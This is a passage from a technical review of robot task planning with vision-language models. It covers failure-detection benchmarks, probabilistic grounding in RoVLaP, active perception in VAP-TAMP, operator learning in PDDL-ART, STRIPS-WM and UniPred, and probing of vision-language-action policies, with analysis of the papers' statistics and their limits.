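Training models specifically for robotics didn't help. All five models trained to detect robot failures scored slightly or clearly below the general models they were built from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81 per cent on a test set in which 80 per cent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labelled 58 as failures. Two models trained for robot work in general scored 0.61 and 0.54. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test Gemini Robotics-ER, Google DeepMind's model for reasoning about robot scenes, so their results don't show whether it does better.

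### Changing the words of the question

Augustin and colleagues also tried 11 wordings of their yes-no question on photographs that didn't contain the object. Two of the three VLMs wrongly answered yes about 80 per cent of the time, and their rates varied fairly little between wordings, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. PaliGemma wrongly answered yes 72 per cent of the time on average, but 31 per cent of the time when the question was "Is [the object] in the image?", a wording that resembled the questions in its training data.

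So rephrasing a predicate's template can change the truth value a robot receives, even when the scene hasn't changed. An auditor who reads Visible(cup) in a log can't tell which sentence the software sent to the VLM, so the log needs to include that sentence. The order of the options can also affect the answer, as the same-letter bias in *STATUS Bench* shows.

### What is still true of current models

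Models' vision has improved quickly. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in *FailBench*, scored 12 per cent on the vision families of Humanity's First Exam, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models would therefore probably score above 0.77 at judging robot attempts. Their improvement at judging contact is harder to predict, because Humanity's First Exam doesn't test contact and the gripper often hides the evidence.

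The models of late 2026 still make errors in counting, position and partly hidden objects, although the best ones make few. The evidence on hallucinated objects, negation and open or closed states comes from 2025 tests of models much weaker than current ones. Humanity's First Exam tests these only incidentally. Its question about mugs without steam involves negation, for example, but a model could also fail it by miscounting.

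GPT-4o's score of 11 per cent in *STATUS Bench* is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would judge a cabinet. An engineer can check for the same bias by photographing the robot's own cabinet open and closed, then asking the model about each photograph with the options in both orders.

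## RoVLaP and active perception: planning with uncertain answers

The planners described so far receive every atom as true or false. Even pix2pred, which lets the VLM answer Unknown, counts that answer as false before planning starts. RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning) instead gives each atom a probability and searches for a plan that works in several possible situations. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks after removing the facts about hidden objects that the benchmark normally supplies.

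### From an answer to a probability

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. RoVLaP sends the VLM one question per atom, such as "Is the cabinet currently open?", and reads the probabilities of three replies: true, false and null. Null means that the image doesn't settle the question. The atom's probability p is then

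p = 0.5 if null is the likeliest reply, and otherwise p = p_true / (p_true + p_false).

If the model gives 0.60 to true, 0.15 to false and 0.25 to null, p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Azran and colleagues added null because VLMs mostly train on questions that are answerable from the image. With only two options, a model may be confident about a cabinet outside the picture.

The rule can change p abruptly. With 0.49 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.50 for null, p is 0.5. If 0.02 moves from null to true, p rises to 0.51 / 0.52 ≈ 0.98.

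As the robot takes more images, the software combines each new p with the atom's previous probability b by adding log odds:

logit(new b) = logit(b) + logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

This is the same as multiplying the odds. An atom at 0.5 has odds of 1:1. An answer of 0.8 has odds of 4:1, so it raises the atom's probability to 0.8. A second answer of 0.8 raises the odds to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. A null answer has odds of 1:1 and changes nothing, so the robot keeps what earlier images showed about a cabinet after the camera turns away. One stray answer also has less effect. If a third image gives 0.2, the odds fall back to 4:1 and the atom is still probably true, whereas a system that kept only the latest answer would switch to false.

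### One plan for several possible states

Multiplying the atoms' probabilities gives a probability for each possible abstract state, and together these make up the robot's belief. The multiplication treats the atoms as independent, which they aren't. To partly correct for this, the software removes states that break known rules and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It gets the rules from Fast Downward, a planner that can work out from the operators which atoms are never true together.

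Suppose the robot has to put a book on a shelf, and the VLM's answers give 0.6 to Holding(book) and 0.3 to On(book, table).

| Where the book is | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| In the gripper | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Neither in the gripper nor on the table | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.34 |
| On the table | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Both at once | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | impossible |

The software collects states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.8 it keeps the top two states in the table, and with 0.9 it keeps the top three.

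Thirty atoms have about a billion possible states, so the software can't list them all. It starts from the likeliest state, flips one atom at a time, and always continues from the likeliest state it hasn't yet used. Azran and colleagues prove that this produces the states in order from most to least likely, but it can take very long when many atoms are undecided. Ten atoms that each have a 0.5 probability of being true, with no rules linking them, have 1,024 equally likely states, and the software would need 922 of them to reach a total probability of 0.9.

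A conformant planner then searches for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the collection, even if the robot never finds out which state is the real one. If there is no such sequence, the software searches for the highest threshold at which a plan exists.

In one of the paper's examples, the camera shows a radio behind the robot's gripper, and the VLM mistakes it for the book in the robot's hand. A planner that accepts this answer sends the robot to the shelf to put down a book it isn't holding. The following plan works either way:

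1. Go to the shelf.
2. Place the book on the shelf.
3. Go to the book.
4. Grasp the book.
5. Go to the shelf.
6. Place the book on the shelf.

If the gripper is empty, step 2 does nothing and the later steps fetch the book. If the robot is holding the book, step 2 achieves the goal, and the robot then needlessly picks the book up and puts it back. The robot has to place before it grasps because grasping requires an empty gripper, and a conformant plan can include an action only if its preconditions hold in every state the plan covers. The paper prints a plan without steps 1 and 5. That plan wouldn't work under the paper's operators, because placing requires the shelf to be within reach and going to the book puts the shelf out of reach.

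Step 2 is possible only because Azran and colleagues rewrote the operator for placing. In the original benchmark by Merler and colleagues, the robot must be holding an object before it can place it, so an empty-handed robot couldn't run step 2. The new operator moves this condition into the effects, so the book ends up on the shelf if the robot was holding it, and otherwise nothing changes. This makes the robot's log harder to read, because someone who sees an empty-handed robot "place the book on the shelf" would reasonably suspect a fault unless the log also lists the states the plan had to cover.

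In another example, the robot has to bring a bowl to the sink, but the bowl is in a closed cabinet. A VLM that plans directly sends the robot straight to grasp the bowl, which fails. RoVLaP's plan opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

ViPlan's simulator helps here, though, because it carries out the action "go to the bowl" by moving the robot directly to a valid end position, even if the robot doesn't know where the bowl is. A real robot would have to search for the bowl, and a fixed sequence of actions can't describe a search in which each step depends on what the robot has found so far.

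### What the guarantee covers

Azran and colleagues prove that if the total error δ is less than the threshold θ, the collection includes the true state, so the plan is sure to cover it. An atom's error is the difference between its probability and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), and δ is the sum of these errors over all the atoms.

The proof compares two bounds on the true state's probability. If the error on an atom is e, the belief assigns probability 1 − e to the atom's true value. The true state's probability is at least the product of these terms, which is at least 1 − δ. If the software had left out the true state, that state's probability would be at most 1 − θ, the share that the collection doesn't cover. Both bounds can hold only if δ is at least θ.

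With a threshold of 0.9, the average error has to be below 0.03 for 30 atoms and below about 0.014 for the 65 atoms of the larger kitchen.

These limits are often stricter than necessary. If every atom's probability is on the right side of 0.5, the true state is the most likely one, so the software collects it first regardless of δ. The theorem is more useful when the VLM is wrong with low confidence. Suppose the error is 0.01 on each of 29 atoms, and the belief assigns probability 0.6 to the wrong value of the thirtieth. The total error is 0.89, so the plan still covers the true state. If the belief assigned 0.95 to that wrong value, the total would be 1.24 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

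Azran and colleagues also prove that the belief eventually becomes accurate enough if the scene stays the same. This requires every informative answer, meaning every answer other than null, to give the truth more probability than the falsehood, by at least a fixed margin γ. Let n be the number of atoms and ρ the share of images that give an informative answer about the atom seen least often. The number of images T is sufficient if

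T > ln(n / θ) / (ρ × ln((1 + γ) / (1 − γ))).

With 30 atoms, a threshold of 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, six images are enough if every informative answer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truth. If the answers assign it only 0.55, the robot needs 35 images.

The paper calls a VLM that meets this requirement "weakly calibrated", which is a little misleading. A model is calibrated in the usual sense if its confidence matches its record, so that about 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives 0.8 are true. Such a model favours the wrong answer in about one in five of these cases, but weak calibration doesn't allow this even once. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), describes the requirement as being better than a random guess. But if every informative answer favours the truth, a system that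 picked the likelier of true and false would never be wrong about a visible atom, and no model in ViPlan's household tasks was that reliable.

When the answers favor the wrong truth value, more images make the belief worse. Suppose the gripper is empty, but the radio is behind it in three similar images, and the model gives Holding(book) a probability of 0.8 for each image. The threshold is 0.9, and the probability of every other atom is practically 0 or 1.

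| Images so far | Odds of Holding(book) | Probability | Does the plan cover an empty gripper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1 | 4:1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 2 | 16:1 | 0.94 | No |
| 3 | 64:1 | 0.98 | No |

After one image, the robot would have had a working plan. The update counts the three images as separate evidence, although the same radio caused all three answers. Such repeated errors were common in Humanity's First Exam. Counting near-identical images only once would help.

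The assumption that the scene stays the same causes another problem. When the robot opens a cabinet, the earlier evidence that it was closed is out of date, but the published pseudocode has no step for discarding it. If that evidence had put the odds at 64:1 for "closed", three new answers of 0.8 for "open" would only bring the atom's probability back to 0.5.

The paper's safety guarantee also depends on the belief. An action is unsafe if the planner hasn't checked its preconditions for the state the robot is actually in. If the most likely state has a probability of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9, a planner that considers only that state has a 50 per cent chance of running an unsafe action, compared with at most 10 per cent for RoVLaP. Both percentages are calculated from the belief, so they are correct only if the belief is correct. Engineers could measure γ and ρ for their own model and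 scenes, as Azran and colleagues suggest, but the paper gives no such measurements for GPT-4.1, the model it used.

### Results without the hidden facts

Azran and colleagues compared RoVLaP with a grounder that plans from a single state and with ViLa, which has the VLM choose the actions. All three used GPT-4.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | Likely number of trials | RoVLaP | Single-state grounder | Direct VLM planning |
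|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 | 86.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Medium | 14 | 57.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| Hard | 9 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The numbers of trials are inferred from the percentages, which match whole numbers out of 15, 14 and 9 (13 of 15 is 86.7 per cent, for example), and from the original benchmark, which has exactly 15, 14 and 9 tasks of the kinds that Azran and colleagues tested. On these counts, RoVLaP solved 27 of 38 tasks, the single-state grounder 9 and the direct planner 7. If the trials are independent, Fisher's exact test for RoVLaP against the grounder gives p-values of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.01 for the three levels. The overall advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few trials, RoVLaP's higher score on hard tasks than on medium ones is little evidence of a real difference.

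Planning for several possible states explains only part of RoVLaP's gain. On the simple tasks, its first plan was valid in 10 of 15 trials, compared with 6 for the grounder. Each system's first plan was valid in 7 of 14 trials on the medium tasks and 2 of 9 on the hard tasks. RoVLaP's advantage on those tasks came later, perhaps because it combined evidence from several images or because it replanned less readily. It made about 2 plans per hard task, while the grounder made about 10. To separate these causes, researchers could test a version that keeps the probabilities but plans only from the most likely state.

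The figures are not directly comparable with those from the original benchmark, in which grounders solved 5 per cent of the household tasks on average. Azran and colleagues made the tasks harder by removing the hidden facts, but they also changed the operators, let the VLM answer "unknown" and put labelled boxes around every visible object that mattered to the task. They tested only 8 of the 16 combinations of task type and difficulty, because on the others the conformant planning software sometimes ran without returning a plan or reporting failure. They did not choose the tasks by their results, and they attribute the problem to the planning software rather than their method, but a robot in a kitchen would have the same problem. If RoVLaP had failed all 37 tasks they left out, its overall success rate would be 36 per cent instead of 71 per cent.

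When planning directly, GPT-4.1 solved 59 per cent of the original household tasks, but only 18 per cent of these 38 tasks, where it was not given the facts about hidden objects. The two sets of tasks differ, but the low score fits Merler and colleagues' test with blank images, which suggested that direct planning in the household tasks relied heavily on the text.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one would probably mistake fewer radios for books. Azran and colleagues note in the earlier version of the paper that the grounder makes this mistake when they remove its object detection, so the example may not be typical of the errors in these tests. Even a better model couldn't see through a cabinet door, so a robot would still need to plan for hidden objects.

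### Asking again and moving the camera

RoVLaP's plans never include an action just to get a better view. In the book example, a picture from the side might quickly resolve the uncertainty that the six-step plan works around. Azran and colleagues leave such actions to future work, but VAP-TAMP, presented in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026), already includes them. It controls a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a camera on the wrist, and uses one of Google's Gemini models as the VLM.

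Like DKPROMPT, VAP-TAMP checks only the preconditions and effects of the current action. For each atom, it does the following:

1. It sends the VLM five versions of the question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and takes the majority answer.
2. If the answers largely agree, it asks the VLM whether the view is good enough to answer the question. If so, it accepts the majority answer.
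3. If the answers conflict or the view isn't good enough, the VLM picks one of six directions: left, right, front, behind, above or closer. The robot moves that way, takes a new picture and starts again.

After a fixed number of attempts, the software accepts the latest majority answer. The planner then receives a plain true or false, even if the five answers never agreed.

Voting works well when errors are independent and each answer is usually right. If each answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. But if each answer is wrong 80 per cent of the time, voting raises the error rate to 94 per cent. This can easily happen with a misleading image, such as the photographs in DASH, where rewording the question made little difference for two of the three VLMs. Five such answers would often be unanimous, and then only the check on the view could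 prompt the robot to move.

The five versions also don't always mean the same thing. For Open(cabinet), one is "Is the cabinet open?" and another is "Is the interior of the cabinet visible and accessible?". If the cabinet is open but faces away from the camera, the correct answers differ. For Inside(cup, cabinet), one version is whether the VLM can see the cup stored inside, so if the door is closed, the correct answer is no even when the cup is there. Disagreement in these cases doesn't show that the VLM is unsure, though it may still help by making the robot move to a better position. The log therefore needs all five questions and answers.

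Oloo and colleagues ran 100 trials on the real robot, 25 for each of four tasks: fetching a cup, cutting a lemon, storing firewood and putting a plate on a shelf. In 72 of them, something went wrong, such as the robot dropping an object or a person moving one. VAP-TAMP succeeded in 88 per cent of trials. OK-Robot, which uses a VLM to handle problems but doesn't move to get a better view, succeeded in 76 per cent. COWP, which uses a language model to work around problems but doesn't plan the robot's movements, succeeded in 69 per cent.

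Oloo and colleagues credit active perception for VAP-TAMP's lead over OK-Robot. This is plausible, because most of VAP-TAMP's remaining failures were physical, while the other systems more often failed because a view was ambiguous. But the systems differ in other ways, so a fairer test would compare VAP-TAMP with a version that couldn't move the camera.

The simulated tests used a fixed viewpoint, so the checks seem useful even without camera movement. Checking both preconditions and effects gave an average success rate of 66.5 per cent over five tasks, compared with 53.0 per cent for effects alone and 41.5 per cent for preconditions alone. Questions about single atoms, such as whether the robot is holding the cup, worked better than asking whether the whole action had succeeded. This is encouraging for robots that plan symbolically, because their operators already list the atoms to check.

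When the robot does move, it needs fewer viewpoints if it follows the VLM's suggestions. A robot that simply visited a set of viewpoints around the object needed 4.35 on average. Extra views don't guarantee a right answer, though, as with the grapes in FailBench. Moving the camera also wouldn't reveal the bowl behind the cabinet door, because the robot has to open the door first.

### Facts that no image can show

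When a robot changes the oil in an engine, it has to remove the oil cap and screw it back on, after which the cap looks the same as one that nobody has touched. If the whole goal is IsFastened(cap), the planner returns an empty plan because the cap is already fastened at the start.

*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) has a VLM write the operators and the planning problem from one demonstration, a short task description and a list of action names. For the oil change, the VLM has to invent a predicate such as IsOpenedOnce(cap), which becomes true when the robot removes the cap and stays true afterwards. The goal can then require that the cap is fastened and that the robot has opened it.

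Whether IsOpenedOnce(cap) is true depends on what happened earlier, so it can't be determined from the current image, even with a better model or viewpoint. RoVLaP's method wouldn't help either. If the VLM correctly answered null every time, the atom would stay at 0.5 however many images the robot took.

PDDL-ART gives the VLM two tools for such cases. One measures the distance between objects. For an atom such as IsHolding(gripper, nut), the VLM decides how close counts as holding. The other tool looks up the atom's most recent recorded value. The VLM chooses for each atom whether to rely on the image or on a tool. The system evaluates each action's preconditions and effects in both the demonstration and the robot's attempt. If the results differ, the VLM revises the operators.

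A recorded value is fairly easy to audit, because a person can look at the images from the step where IsOpenedOnce(cap) became true. But if the value is wrong, later images can't correct it, which could also happen with cooked(patty1) in pix2pred.

Kamale and Berenson tested the system on six simulated tasks, four with engines and two in a kitchen, with ten trials each. A trial counted as a success if the plan matched the demonstrated task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, PDDL-ART succeeded in 93.3 per cent of trials. The same model succeeded in 78.3 per cent when it reasoned in writing and planned directly. For the oil change, these are the results at each stage:

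| Version, with GPT-5.5 | Correct plans out of 10 | Empty plans out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the operators and problem | 0 | 3 |
| After checks made before the robot acts | 3 | 1 |
| After checks against the robot's attempt | 9 | 0 |
| Direct planning with written reasoning | 6 | 0 |

The last round of checks had the largest effect, but it includes feedback about failed actions as well as the two tools, so the tools may not account for all of it. Kamale and Berenson also warn that a hallucinated truth value could lead the VLM to "correct" an operator that was already right.

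One of the paper's stated questions is whether VLMs can recognise which predicates can't be judged from an image and choose a suitable tool for them, but its only evidence is the success rate for whole tasks. It doesn't report how often the VLM looked up IsOpenedOnce(cap) in the record rather than guessing from a picture of a fastened cap. Researchers could measure this directly by having people label which predicates can be judged from an image, then counting how often the VLM chooses the wrong source for each kind.

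## STRIPS-WM, UniPred and probes: symbols computed by trained networks

A VLM uses a predicate's name when it judges whether an atom is true. A network trained on the robot's own images can also compute truth values. It may suit the robot's workplace better, but it doesn't use the predicate's name, and the predicate may not have one.

### STRIPS-WM: operators over unnamed bits

*STRIPS-WM* describes a system that starts with very little. Its data consist of an image, the number of an action, and the image taken afterwards, repeated thousands of times. Nobody tells the learner which objects exist or what an action does. Picking up the same mug from two places counts as two unrelated actions. Learning has three stages:

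1. **From images to a graph.** A network compresses each image into a code of five or seven numbers, each with five possible values. To keep the code useful for planning, the software also trains one network to predict the next code from the current code and the action, and another to guess the action from the two codes. Images with the same code become one node of a graph, and recorded actions become arrows between nodes.
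2. **From the graph to operators.** A constraint solver assigns a row of bits to every node and an operator to every action. The operators have to allow every recorded action, and their effects should produce the bits of the node it led to.
3. **From images to bits.** An image classifier learns to predict the bits directly. For a new task, the robot gets a start image and a goal image, and a breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans before longer ones, looks for a route between their bits.

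Operators with no preconditions would fit the data if the solver used only recorded successes. The solver therefore treats any action that the robot never tried at a node as probably impossible there, which is another closed-world assumption. When the researchers removed this rule, the model of a dinner table collapsed to two distinct states and solved no tasks. But the rule can also make the model exclude possible actions because the robot never tried them. In one example, the shortest route in the learned graph takes 20 actions when four would be enough, because the robot had never seen one of the intermediate arrangements.

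The system solved every test task with three identical blocks in three stacks, and every task with photographs of a real dinner table. On a simulated dinner table, it succeeded less often as the plans got longer. Searching with the first stage's predicted codes, without preconditions or effects, did much worse. On the real table, a search restricted to the recorded arrows solved 93.5 per cent of tasks. The symbolic structure therefore improved planning, even though the symbols had no names.

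In a physics simulation with a robot arm, the classifier got 99.7 per cent of the familiar arrangements right despite small camera shifts. When an object landed between two of the usual places, the bits became unreliable and the system could not recover.

The main ancestor of this approach is Latplan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga introduced in 2018. Latplan also turns images into bits and plans over them, but it trains the bits so that a second network can redraw the image from them. A person can therefore view each step of a plan as a picture, which isn't possible with STRIPS-WM. A later version of Latplan, adapted to use the same action numbers as STRIPS-WM, merged the 16 states of the blocks task into 13 and solved 67 of 600 planning problems. Applying STRIPS-WM's solver to the same 13-state graph raised the number solved to 113. Better operators therefore helped, but they could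 not restore the distinctions lost in the image code.

### What a reader can make of the bits

The blocks model has nine bits and 18 operators. These are four of them:

| Action | Must be true | Must be false | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick2 | b2 | b0 | b0 | b2 |
| pick5 | b3 | b1 | b1 | b3 |
| pick8 | b7 | – | – | b7 |
| place4 | – | b2, b3, b4, b5 | b2, b4 | – |

Even the words "pick" and "place" are additions for the reader's benefit, since the learner had only numbers.

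A patient reader can decode this model. If positions 1 to 3 are the bottoms of the three stacks, 4 to 6 the second layer and 7 to 9 the third, all 18 operators fit a single interpretation. Bit b7 is true when the second stack has three blocks, and b3 is true when it has at least two. Four other bits have equally simple meanings for the other stacks.

The remaining three, b0, b1 and b2, together encode which stacks have exactly one block. For example, the first stack has exactly one block when at most one of the three bits is true. No bit records whether the hand is empty, which has to be worked out from the number of blocks in the stacks. The solver looks for bits that fit the recorded actions with few effects and preconditions, and a code can do this as well as bits that each record a separate fact.

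Looking at the scenes where a bit is true is quicker than decoding operators, and *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers* (2023) interprets its learned codes this way. It wouldn't have helped much with b0, which is true in 10 of the 16 states, because those 10 share no obvious feature.

The model of the simulated dinner table has 35 bits and 70 operators. Picking up the peach from place 4 requires b5, b6, b9 and b31 to be false, and it makes b0, b1, b5, b16 and b24 true. An auditor would have to find out what a bit represents before checking whether that precondition is a coincidence, like the plastic cup in pix2pred.

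### UniPred: proposed by a language model, trained on demonstrations

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UniPred, a system that combines the two approaches. A language model proposes predicates and predicts how each skill changes them. UniPred then trains a classifier for each predicate on the robot's demonstrations.

In one task, the robot has to put all the toys from a table into a box and then wipe the table. The language model, GPT-4o by default, receives an unfinished PDDL file that lists the skills, and completes it. For each predicate it proposes, the software extracts a pattern of effects. For a predicate meaning that the hand is empty, the pattern might be:

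| Skill | Effect | What the classifier has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a toy from the table | becomes false | true before, false after |
| Place a toy in the box | becomes true | false before, true after |
| Push the box | none | the same before and after |
| Wipe the table | none | the same before and after |

This pattern replaces labelled images. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* used a similar method, but with actions that people defined. In UniPred, the language model guesses the definition, so the system needs a way to detect bad guesses. If the pattern contradicts the demonstrations, for example by having a predicate become true twice without becoming false in between, no classifier can satisfy it and the training error stays high. UniPred converts the error into a score out of 100 and sends it to the language model, which proposes another pattern.

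Across four simulated domains, UniPred solved 94 per cent of new tasks with this loop, but only 25 per cent when the language model completed the file once and could not revise its guesses. After the loop, a search like pix2pred's selects the predicates useful for planning.

UniPred computes "no toy is on the table" from the atoms for the individual toys, as VisualPredicator does with its derived predicates. This avoids the mistake in pix2pred's Cleanup model, where picking up one object made the whole table count as clear. Without this step, UniPred solved none of the simulated table-cleaning tasks.

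### Trained classifiers against VLM labels

Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with pix2pred on photographs of two real tasks, cleaning the table and retrieving objects from behind obstacles. They trained UniPred's classifiers on 20 demonstrations per task. The classifiers use features that DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, computes separately for each object.

In these cluttered scenes, pix2pred failed to propose HandEmpty and labelled other atoms inconsistently, so it could not learn a reliable model. Wang and colleagues therefore gave it the correct predicates, and in a second version they also gave it some of the correct truth values. The table shows the percentage of new tasks for which each system found a correct plan.

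| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92 | 98 |
| pix2pred with the correct predicates | 33 | 18 |
| pix2pred with the correct predicates and some correct truth values | 73 | 87 |
| ViLa with demonstrations | 0 | 13 |

The jump from the second row to the third confirms that wrong truth values caused many of pix2pred's failures. The comparison is not quite a fair test of VLMs, though. UniPred's classifiers were trained in the same setting and processed one object at a time, while the VLM was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. Each domain also had only five new tasks, each tested repeatedly with different images. It is unknown how a late-2026 VLM would compare.

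In the physical robot tests, a method scored 1 if it succeeded on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval, compared with 0.87 and 0.95 for a person choosing the same robot's skills. Most of UniPred's remaining failures came from misjudged atoms in situations unlike the demonstrations.

### What happens to the name

The trained classifier doesn't use the word "HandEmpty". It has to produce the right pattern of changes, and it can do so using any visible feature that changes at the right moments, such as whether the robot's fingers are apart. In successful demonstrations, the fingers are apart when the hand is empty and closer together when it holds something, so the training data can't distinguish an open hand from an empty one. If the robot closes its fingers on nothing, a classifier that relies on finger position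 would wrongly report that the hand is holding something. The height rule for Holding failed in a similar way, but a person could read that rule.

Some predicates can't be trained this way. No skill changes whether a cup is plastic, so the pattern for IsPlastic contains only "no change", and a classifier that always outputs true satisfies it. UniPred relies on people to supply such predicates.

Wang and colleagues tested the InBox and HandEmpty classifiers on 100 photographs each, with new objects and backgrounds. The original versions performed poorly, especially HandEmpty. After the researchers added 20 altered copies of the original training images, accuracy reached 97 per cent for InBox and 88 per cent for HandEmpty. This suggests that the first HandEmpty classifier had relied partly on the old surroundings, which people could not have learned from its name.

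The names of the skills and known predicates in the prompt affected UniPred's learning speed more than its success rate. When Wang and colleagues removed them, UniPred still solved 91.9 per cent of new tasks in three simulated domains, compared with 92.3 per cent with the names, but learning took just over five hours instead of about an hour and a half. The system from *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, which learns predicates without a language model, did about as well as UniPred on the real photographs once it could also use derived predicates.

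UniPred's labels are not always informative either. In the wiping example, the condition that the table is clear refers to a predicate called P_toy_table_0. The label gives only the object types and a number, so the reader has to infer that the predicate means "on" from how the skills change it.

### Probing a robot policy

The other option is to leave the internal variables unnamed and read them afterwards. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs robot motions, without a list of atoms or a symbolic planner. Its internal variables form a latent representation that may still contain the facts a symbolic planner would need.

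Researchers look for such facts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal variables of a finished network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each of 33 levels inside the network, its state is a list h of 4,096 numbers. For each atom, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

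where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The simulator supplied the correct truth values.

In each task, the robot had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. Lu and colleagues defined 224 atoms about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the action, such as grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate). They recorded five successful attempts at each of ten tasks. They kept each attempt whole when they divided the data, so the probe was never tested on frames from an attempt it had trained on. They also removed atoms that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the training frames.

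The probes were more than 90 per cent accurate at most levels. Lu and colleagues connected them to DIARC, a symbolic robot architecture, with a screen that shows the camera image next to the predicted atoms. This display resembles the log of a VLM-as-grounder system. DIARC could use the atoms to spot contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on a plate and in a drawer.

The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. An atom that is false in 95 per cent of frames passes the filter, and a probe that always answers false for it is right 95 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues do not report this baseline. Except for the two bowls, every object started in the same place in every task, so a probe that recognised the task and the stage of the movement could infer most of the atoms. The researchers acknowledge that this made the problem much easier.

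### Facts that are present but not used

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is somewhere in the network, not that the policy uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something and see whether the robot's motion changes.

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, kept the image fixed and changed the instruction, for example from picking up the black bowl to picking up the ramekin. A probe on OpenVLA's internal variables identified the new target every time. They counted the motion as changed only if it differed by more than it did in 95 per cent of cases where they merely reworded the instruction. By that standard, changing the target changed the motion in 6.8 per cent of 600 cases, barely more than the 5 per cent for rewording.

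Jin and colleagues' controls show why the probe's perfect score is weak evidence. A probe without the image also scored 100 per cent, because the instruction named the target. Accuracy fell to 28 per cent with randomly assigned labels, so the probe hadn't just memorised its answers. The researchers then described the target only by its position relative to another object. The probe again scored 100 per cent, compared with 59 per cent without the image and 66 per cent with an image from another example, so it had found information that depended on the scene. The robot's motion changed noticeably in only 6 of the 100 cases that most clearly needed the image.

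They also copied the internal state for the new instruction into the network while it processed the old one. This had little effect on the motion, but they tried it at only one level and call the test preliminary. Octo, another robot policy, was much more responsive and changed its motion in 43 per cent of the target swaps. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same mismatch in two newer VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The instructed target could be decoded almost perfectly with probes, but the robots followed it unreliably.

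*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that probes could classify the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy in all five VLAs tested. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. But when the instruction was blank, editing the internal variables at the instruction's position made the robot pursue the right goal in four of the five models, while random edits did not. This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the network uses the goal information.

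In another experiment, they recorded π0.5's internal variables during one task on a real robot arm and inserted them during another. They then moved the first task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the object's old position, sometimes closing on empty air. The researchers conclude that these variables represent a place rather than an object. However, they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate the motion, and the network has probably settled most of the movement by then. Without the insertion, the arm did go to the moved object. The result is therefore better evidence of what those layers contain than of whether π0.5 can locate an object.

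It does show that a probe's label can be misleading. If the bowl is always in the same place during training, a probe for should-move-towards(bowl) may instead detect movement towards that place. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a probe trained only on a red mug reports the mug's position regardless of the instruction.

How much a model's internal variables change is not a reliable guide to how much its predicted motion changes, either. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T N1.7's predicted motion but changed the overall pattern of its internal variables comparatively little.

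### The three approaches compared

| Approach | Can a person read the state? | Does the choice of action depend only on the state shown? |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS-WM | Only after decoding the bits | Yes |
| UniPred | Mostly, but the name doesn't determine the test | Yes |
| Probed VLA | Yes, for the atoms someone chose to probe | No |

Predicates that a VLM judges would get a yes in both columns when a symbolic planner chooses the actions. The last column covers only which skill runs next. UniPred's skill for pushing the box, for example, is a network that turns images into motions, so its movements can depend on image details that the atoms don't include.

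The difference in the last column matters when the list is wrong. If UniPred gets an atom wrong, the planner acts on the mistake, so the log shows a real cause of the robot's behaviour. With a probe, the VLA may still do the right thing despite the error. It is more dangerous when the probe is right but the robot acts wrongly, for example when the probe identifies the ramekin as the target while the arm moves towards the bowl.

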